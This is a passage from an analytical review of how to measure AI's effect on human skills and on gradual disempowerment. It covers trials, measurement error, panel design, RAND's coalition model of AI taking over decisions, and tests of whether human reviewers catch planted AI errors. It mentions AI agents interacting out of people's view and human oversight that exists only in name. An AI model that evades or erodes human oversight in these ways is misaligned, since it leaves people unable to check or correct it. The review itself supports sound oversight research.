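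Some other trials have found losses, some gains and some no difference. Fan reviews two that found losses. In the first, by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school students practised maths and then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, but a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers caused no detectable loss. In the second, Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had not, and a drop in effort just after losing AI can't explain a gap 45 days later.

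*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found the opposite. Students who had access to AI while learning did better on a test without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Fan reports a sample of 211 students and an initial gain of 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Access to AI also made students more likely to break the rules on the first test, so cheating may account for some of the initial gain.

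Several trials found better work with AI but no clear change without it:

- *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) gave 75 students in a university course on mathematical proofs early access to AI tools and 78 students later access. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but the two groups did about equally well on an exam without AI (69.95 and 71.52).
- *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI helped people play a game better but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. They still rated their own unaided play more highly than people who had never had help.
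- *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that a code generator did not harm beginners' learning, and that those who already knew more about programming remembered more after using it.

These results are compatible if the effect depends on whether people use AI for answers or for explanations. However, Fan notes that only three of the trials reviewed randomly assigned the kind of help people received. In the others, stronger students may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

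### Measuring a trend without records of AI use

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of incomplete records by using no records of AI use. It analyses data from ALEKS, a maths platform with more than four million students a year. Students can paste a word problem into any chatbot, but getting a chatbot to do a problem that involves moving points on a graph is much harder. If students were using AI from any provider, their results on the two kinds of problem should have diverged after ChatGPT's release.

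Over eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. On college placement tests, a similar divergence appeared only when students worked unsupervised.

The researchers then looked at randomly assigned questions on supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer on a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of answers had been correct at the start (odds of 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5), a 25% fall would leave 53% correct (odds of 1.125). On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were using AI during the test.

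Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring a trend outside an experiment, but its estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. The researchers didn't follow individual students from practice to test, so they can't show that the students who used AI were the ones who did worse. They also can't tell whether students forgot the material or never learned it. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS.

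### Why there is no population rate

None of this evidence supports a statement such as "5% of adults have lost writing skills because of AI". The experiments cover doctors at a few clinics, students on particular courses and people who take part in online studies. Most of the experiments last between an hour and a few months. Provider logs cover far more people but don't include tests of what those people can do without AI. Fan concludes that existing measurements can't determine whether AI is eroding skill formation across a population.

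To estimate such a rate, researchers would need to test the same representative sample repeatedly without AI and link the results to each person's total AI use. The large international surveys do only part of this. PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving in representative samples. Its second round ran in 2022 and 2023, around the time of ChatGPT's release, so it could serve as a baseline. But each round tests different people, and the first two were about ten years apart. PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, also draws a new sample each time.

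Testing a new sample of people each time can show that a population's average skill has fallen, but not whose skills fell. Germany's National Educational Panel Study comes closer to showing this because it tests some of the same people more than once. None of the three studies appears to link test scores to records of each person's AI use across providers. Without those records, a fall in scores could equally come from changes in schooling, migration or reading habits.

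### When "non-users" use a rival

Suppose a researcher has test scores for a representative sample, but AI records from only one provider. People who use AI heavily for a year lose 10 points on an unaided test, whichever provider they use, and everyone else's scores stay the same. The researcher classifies anyone missing from the provider's records as a non-user, but 40% of these people use a rival provider just as heavily.

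average loss among recorded users = 10 points

average loss among recorded "non-users" = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 points

measured effect = 10 − 4 = 6 points

The researcher would underestimate the loss by 40%. She would also need about 2.8 times as many people to detect it ((10 ÷ 6)²).

The size of this error depends on which provider supplied the records. In the March 2026 Ipsos poll, 50% of US adults had used some AI service in the past week, 31% had used ChatGPT and 3% had used Claude. Of the 69% who had not used ChatGPT, 28% (19 ÷ 69) had used another AI service. Of the 97% who had not used Claude, 48% (47 ÷ 97) had. If all AI users lost 10 points, a study based on ChatGPT's records would measure a loss of 7.2 points, and one based on Claude's would measure a loss of 5.2.

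The error can also create a false trend. If the share of "non-users" who actually use a rival service rose from 10% to 40%, a constant skill loss of 10 points would appear as 9 points at first and 6 points later, so AI would seem to be getting less harmful.

Randomised trials have the same problem when participants ignore the rules. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and checking screen recordings.

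### When recorded use is a poor guide to true use

Dividing people into users and non-users discards information about how much they use AI. A researcher could instead estimate how many points people lose for each weekly hour of use. Random errors in the recorded hours make this estimate too small.

Suppose true use varies between people with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 hours). The records add random errors with a variance of 200, so recorded use has a variance of 225. The correlation between recorded and true use is then √(25 ÷ 225) = 0.33. The slope shrinks by the square of this correlation:

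measured slope = true slope × correlation²

If people really lose 0.9 points for each weekly hour, the researcher will find a loss of only 0.9 × 0.11, or about 0.1 points. Many people who appear to be heavy users are moderate users with a large error in their records, so their scores are not much lower than anyone else's.

The researcher also needs a bigger sample to find any effect at all. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% significance level, she needs roughly:

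people needed = 7.85 ÷ correlation²

If true AI use has a correlation of −0.20 with test scores, a researcher needs about 196 people to detect it. With the noisy records, the correlation shrinks to −0.067 and she needs about 1,770 people, nine times as many. The larger sample makes the effect detectable, but the estimated slope is still only 11% of its true size.

The correlation of 0.33 comes from the study that compared people's own reports with their desktop browsing histories, and neither measures true use perfectly. If both were equally noisy and their errors were unrelated, each would have a correlation of √0.33 = 0.57 with true use. A third of the slope would then remain, and three times the sample would be enough. The 89% loss of slope assumes that one of the two measures is perfect and the researcher uses the other.

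### How errors can exaggerate harm

Random errors in records of AI use make harm look smaller, so if all errors were random, any loss that researchers found would be a minimum. But many errors are not random, and these can make the loss look larger than it is.

Weaker performers may use AI more because they need more help. Suppose AI has no effect on skill in a class of 100 students, half of whom score 60 and half 80. Forty of the weaker students use AI, but only 20 of the stronger ones do:

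average for users = (40 × 60 + 20 × 80) ÷ 60 = 66.7

average for non-users = (10 × 60 + 30 × 80) ÷ 40 = 75

AI seems to lower scores by 8.3 points, although it has no effect on them. Testing everyone at the start would show that the gap was already there, but it would not fully solve the problem if some students started using AI because they were falling behind.

The second trial by Liu and colleagues shows how large such differences can be. In the group with access to AI, people who asked for direct answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who reported not using AI solved 89%, a gap of 24 points. The randomised comparison found a gap of only 6. The non-users did much better than the comparison group's 77%, although neither had any help from AI, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. (There were only 37 of them, and a short test at the start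 had shown no significant difference.)

Under-reporting can make the estimated loss of skill too large or too small. Suppose people who don't use AI score 80 and people who use it for 10 hours a week score 70, a true loss of 1 point per weekly hour. If the users report only 5 hours, the loss will appear to be 2 points per weekly hour. Records from a single provider can have the same effect. If everyone divides their use evenly between two providers, one provider's log will contain half of each person's hours, and the estimated loss per hour will be twice the true loss.

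When some users deny using AI, its apparent effect on skill depends on which users deny it. Suppose AI has no effect, and that a group of 100 users and a group of 100 non-users each contain 50 people who score 60 and 50 who score 80. If 25 of the stronger users deny their use, the admitted users average 66.7 and the apparent non-users 72, so AI looks harmful. If 25 of the weaker users deny it instead, the averages are 73.3 and 68, and AI looks beneficial.

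Denial of AI use may be common. Rismanchian and colleagues cite their earlier study of 70 undergraduates, in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

### A panel that could track skills

A workable design would track a panel of people over time, test them regularly without AI and randomly stagger when they get access to it. Fan proposes a version for students that links their AI conversations, with their consent, to later unaided tests. A version for the whole population would need to cover every provider and include people who don't use AI.

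To record total use, researchers would recruit people at randomly chosen addresses and combine donated message counts from all their AI services with device tracking and a short survey about work accounts. A single classifier could label delegation in the conversations of participants who also shared them.

Some members would give only partial records. Researchers could compare partial and complete records for the members who gave both, estimate what fraction of the slope remains when records are partial, and divide the measured slope by that fraction. In the earlier example, dividing the measured loss of 0.1 points by 0.11 gives the true loss of about 0.9. This works only if the errors are random and similar in the rest of the panel.

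Members would take supervised tests without AI at the start and every six months, in skills they already have and skills they are learning. Paying them for correct answers would encourage effort. A second test a few days later, with no AI use in between, would help separate a lasting loss of skill from a brief drop in effort.

The tests should also include a skill that AI rarely helps with, as ALEKS does with its graph problems. If scores fell equally on everything, AI would be an unlikely cause. Every round needs to cover the same topics at the same difficulty. Fan learned this from reanalysing the conversations and grades of 181 university students. They did much better on assignments with AI than on exams without it, but the two differed in so many other ways that Fan could not attribute the gap to AI.

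Researchers can't keep half of a population away from AI for a year, but they could stagger access by giving a randomly chosen half of the panel a free subscription to a coding or writing agent now and the other half the same subscription a year later. The trial in the proofs course used this approach on a small scale.

Suppose 70% of the early group and 30% of the later group use an agent during the first year, because some people in the later group buy their own. If the early group's unaided scores end up 2 points lower:

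loss per person whose use changed = 2 ÷ (0.70 − 0.30) = 5 points

The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so this comparison avoids the problem of weaker performers choosing AI. It assumes that the offer affects skills only by changing whether people use an agent. The result applies only to people who use one because it is free, and they may differ from those who would have bought one anyway.

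Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, smaller than those in most trials. For an effect of 0.15, the required sample changes as follows:

| Assumption | People needed |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the early group uses an agent and nobody in the later group does | 1,400 |
| 70% of the early group and 30% of the later group use one | 8,700 |
| Researchers also adjust for starting scores, which have a correlation of 0.8 with later scores | 3,100 |
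| A quarter of the panel drops out | 4,200 |

Testing everyone at the start therefore reduces the required sample by almost two thirds. A panel of 4,200 could estimate an average effect, but it would be too small to estimate effects separately for most occupations or for users of small providers. The panel would also have to run for years to show whether losses accumulate, and the AI tools would change in the meantime.

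People might reasonably worry that an employer would use such records to find out which staff can't work without AI, or that a university would use them to look for cheating. Fan proposes that a separate research team hold the data and delete it after a fixed period, that nobody use it for decisions about individuals, and that students be able to refuse without any academic penalty. These rules would also improve the data, because people who fear punishment have a reason to hide their AI use.

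## Tracking gradual disempowerment with usage data

Gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence to AI, could happen because people lose skills. But people could also keep all their skills and lose influence because institutions no longer need them. Usage data covers only part of this process.

### The argument in six steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument to economies, cultures and states:

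1. These systems currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because the systems need their work. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to educate its citizens.
3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, the systems need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
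4. Some incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI could pursue them more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other. For example, a company that grows rich from AI can lobby for weaker rules on AI.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes.

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI system seeking power. Firms and governments that insist on human decisions could lose out to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues cite oil-funded states as a partial precedent, because these states depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

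The third step concerns how much institutions rely on people. Usage data could miss a change in this because it measures how much people rely on AI. For example, an insurer could replace its whole claims department with software, and the number of people using AI would hardly change.

### The proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose indicators for each system. Few have a regular public source:

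| System | Indicator | Existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers' share of GDP | National accounts. The US share has been around 60% for over a century |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No regular source |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | No regular source |
| Economy | AI spending that nobody supervises | No regular source |
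| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that AI creates | Partial. Chat logs contain drafts, but not how many people read them |
| Culture | Number and depth of relationships with AI | Partial. Researchers have studied this in surveys and in one provider's conversations |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Researchers can measure it from published laws, but AI is only one possible cause |
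| Politics | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Individual cases |
| Politics | Whether elections and other democratic mechanisms still influence policy | Political scientists study this, but rarely isolate the effect of AI |

Even the best-measured economic indicators could give a late warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

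In politics, the evidence is mostly striking cases. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, by one of the paper's coauthors, reports that Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens with online public services. Its appointment doesn't show how many decisions officials have handed over to it. The number of reported cases can also grow just because people search harder for them.

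### When heavy use gives people more influence

The main objection to using adoption figures as a warning sign is that AI often helps people get what they want. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in an important sense. Dana, the data analyst, asked ChatGPT nine questions about tenancy law and then wrote to her landlord herself, which probably strengthened her position. A message count doesn't distinguish her from someone who sends nine messages asking a chatbot whether to leave their partner and then does whatever it recommends.

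A higher message count can even be a sign of less disempowerment. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 249,834 conversations, found that people bring AI consequential work that is hard to reverse, but also engage more actively as the stakes rise. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about trivial ones. Treating long conversations as a sign of disempowerment would therefore give the worst scores to some of the people supervising the AI most closely.

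Heavy delegation also doesn't prove that people are losing influence. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), 57% of survey respondents felt that AI had made their skills more valuable, and this share was higher among people who delegated more. These are the opinions of Claude users, and people who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more. But the result is a reason not to count every delegated task as lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question.

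The forum post suggests adding interviews to adoption figures, asking people whether they feel disempowered, and testing whether they can predict what a system will do. It also considers formal measures of power, but notes that having many options isn't enough. Someone with a remote control for the whole universe would have little power if they didn't know what the buttons did. One reply gives the example of a piano, which offers fewer sounds than a computer program but gives most people more control over the music.

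### Signs of disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, examines what people said to Claude instead of how often they used it. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might let a chatbot write their comment to the planning authority and submit a text that doesn't express their view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

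A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking Claude "should I send this now?" is a mild case of handing over an action, while leaving many decisions in several areas of life to Claude is a severe one.

The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The most common form of severe disempowerment potential was the potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but both were above 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, which the study treats as a risk factor rather than disempowerment.

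Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was much more common. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

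The severe rates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Claude rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. By that measure, Claude and a person would agree even if Claude chose "severe" and the person chose "moderate". If 0.5% of conversations were really moderate and Claude rated a tenth of them severe, those errors would add 0.05 percentage points to the severe rate.

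The researchers tracked change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. This roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase was gradual, so the releases can't fully explain it. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

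The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential may have risen because different people are rating conversations, or because users have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models could also raise it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and another 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model prevents 300 of the complaints, the share rises from 5% to 7.1% (50 ÷ 700), although the number of conversations with disempowerment potential hasn't changed.

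### From one provider to a population

These results show that such conversations happen and which topics carry the most risk on Claude, but they don't give a rate for all chatbots. The researchers expect rates to differ between providers because the models and users differ.

The mix of topics alone could make a large difference to a provider's overall rate. Suppose the rate of moderate or severe potential is 0.5% for software conversations and 3% for all others. A provider with 40% software conversations would have an overall rate of 2%, and one with 10% would have a rate of 2.75%, even if their models behaved identically.

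The share of conversations that are severe also doesn't tell us the share of people affected. If every user has 200 conversations a year and 0.076% of all conversations are severe, up to 15.2% of users could have one severe conversation each (200 × 0.076%). If all of the affected users' conversations are severe, only 0.076% of users are affected. The study examined conversations separately, so it can't distinguish between these cases. Tracking a person's conversations would be even harder if they used several providers.

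The instructions for rating conversations are public, so other companies could apply the same method. Even then, the results would describe individuals and could miss some forms of disempowerment. For example, a person with accurate beliefs and authentic values can still have no influence over the software that decides their insurance claim.

### Testing whether human review works

Many organisations respond to this worry by requiring a person to approve what an AI system proposes. The forum post suggests testing whether these reviewers are only rubber-stamping by sending them proposals they should reject.

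Medical researchers have already tested on a small scale how well people catch AI errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and a similar share of the planted omissions. If 20 of every 1,000 drafts contained a serious error and doctors caught 30% of them, 14 would reach patients with a doctor's approval.

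Planted errors are a better measure of how well people check AI recommendations than the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that people reject. Suppose a bank's AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 loan recommendations and a reviewer catches half, so she overrides 5%. If a better model makes 20 mistakes and she still catches half, the override rate falls to 1%, and it looks as if she has nearly stopped checking. If the bank planted 40 errors each time, she would catch about 20 both times, which would show that she checks as well as before.

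One reply to the post objects that these tests mainly cover the failures their designers expect. They also miss failures that come from the organisation. A reviewer may spot an error but fear the legal consequences of reporting it, or her managers may take months to respond. If reviewers catch and report 60% of errors and managers act on half of those reports, only 30% of errors are corrected.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. It recommends testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer, and whether their objections change outcomes.

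Time may be the first of these to run out. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Anthropic uses AI far more than most employers do, so this doesn't describe other workplaces today, though they could come to resemble it.

### How many people a decision still needs

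In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking who has the power to settle a decision. Their work for the research organisation RAND uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can settle a matter if its members agree. It is *minimal* if removing any one member would end that power.

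Suppose a five-member panel awards research grants by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of them. The funder then replaces the human members with AI systems one at a time:

| Panel | Size of a minimal coalition | Average number of people in one | Fewest people who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 4 people, 1 AI | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 3 people, 2 AIs | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
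| 2 people, 3 AIs | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |

The shift is clear from the composition of a minimal coalition but not from its size, which never changes. The last replacement matters most because the AI systems can then outvote the people. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider setting a minimum number of people for high-stakes decisions, such as military ones.

In this model, people can lose influence in three ways. They can drop out of the deciding group, AI systems can join it, or AI can control which options the group considers. The third is the hardest to notice. If software selects 10 of 500 grant applications and five people vote on those 10, the decision still appears to be made entirely by people.

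The model ends in a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so analysts would need to track who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions exist. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse this outcome: the AI systems would have to agree, people might have lost the necessary expertise, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly. He also says that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations.

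RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model could affect human decision-making. These audits will need records from inside organisations, because a chat log doesn't show who made the final decision.

### AI use that has no individual user

Measures that count people miss AI that runs inside an institution. Suppose Dana's employer connects its claims software to an AI model through an API, and the model decides 200,000 claims a year:

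| Source | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Survey of individuals | Almost nothing, since few claimants know that AI was involved |
| AI provider's logs | At least 200,000 requests from one business account |
| Survey of firms | One firm that uses AI |
| Insurer's own records | 200,000 decisions, and possibly how many a person changed |

API data helps with the second row. Anthropic analysed a million API transcripts alongside a million Claude conversations in 2025, and its June 2026 report gives separate monthly figures for the API. But the API data covers only requests that customers send directly to Anthropic. A transcript that shows a model assessing a claim may not show whether an employee checked the result or how the decision affected the claimant.

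User counts don't capture the activity of AI agents. By August 2026, according to Wilmers and colleagues, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Anthropic expects AI systems to interact with each other more, perhaps in ways that people and simple classifiers can't follow. If one company's purchasing agent negotiated with a supplier's sales agent, and the two ran on different providers' models, each provider would have half of a negotiation written entirely by AI.

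Firm surveys at least include businesses whose AI has no individual user. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), which argues that no single indicator can capture this kind of change, cites Eurostat figures showing that the share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023 and 20.0% in 2025. Allen's figure for US firms, about 18% at the end of 2025, is similar.

These surveys show how far AI has spread among firms, but they count a company that uses it to edit emails the same as one that uses it to decide claims. They would be more useful if they also asked which decisions AI makes without a person's approval and whether staff could take over those decisions within a week.

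### The case against the hypothesis

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out how societies react. In the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes the problem worse. Jedlička expects people to organise, fight back and change course, as they have with earlier technologies. He thinks it is implausible that society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

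Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat resistance to disempowerment, since countries that limit AI could fall behind those that don't. Whether this happens probably depends on how much an institution gains from replacing people and how easily its rivals can do the same. For example, a hospital with no local competitor can more easily leave decisions to people than a trading firm can.

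Jedlička's objection also applies to measurement. If a council drops an AI planning system after residents protest, the protest is evidence of human influence, but usage data would show only that a provider lost a customer. If a published warning led people to act, the trend might reverse, which would make the warning look mistaken.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes, as the disempowerment argument assumes. If they don't, a fall in human influence from today's level would be a poor measure of how much people have lost, and institutions might not respond to a warning.

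Even supporters of the idea disagree about how disempowerment would happen. In *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, one of the paper's coauthors doubts that loss of skills would necessarily lead to total disempowerment. A commenter replies that people who oversee automated AI safety research could lose the ability to judge it and end up approving bad work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter standard for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, and no usage figure can establish the second condition.

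### Gaps that would delay a warning

The lack of data on institutional decisions is probably the most serious gap. If every insurer in a country automated its claims handling over five years, surveys of individuals might show no change. The firm survey would also miss the change if the insurers had already reported using AI because their staff used chatbots.

Employment data could be late too. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Suppose a claims department of 100 people loses 10% of its staff each year and stops replacing them. After five years, 59 remain (100 × 0.9⁵) without any layoffs, and the company has trained nobody new who could take over from the AI.

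Measures of individual benefit can hide a shared loss. In an economic model from MIT, accurate AI advice helps each person but gives them less reason to learn for themselves, which erodes the general knowledge that everyone draws on. For example, programmers who get answers from a chatbot may stop posting solutions on public forums. Each would report saving time while the forums went out of date.

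Changes in classification can also hide a trend. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, automation fell sharply in Anthropic's API data between November 2025 and February 2026 because of a change in how workflows were classified. A reader unaware of the change might conclude that businesses were taking work back from AI.

### Gaps that would raise a false alarm

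A new definition can make reliance on AI appear to rise suddenly. Reported adoption jumped when the Census Bureau widened its question to firms about AI use, and an analyst who overlooked the change could mistake the jump for a sudden transfer of work to AI.

Relying on short trends from one product is just as risky. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months. At that pace, the share would reach 100% in another 41 months. But Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that collaborative use had increased slightly by February 2026, and PPC Land reports that it rose from 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 53%. People may have become more involved in their work with Claude, or they may have moved delegated tasks to Claude Code, which the chat data doesn't cover.
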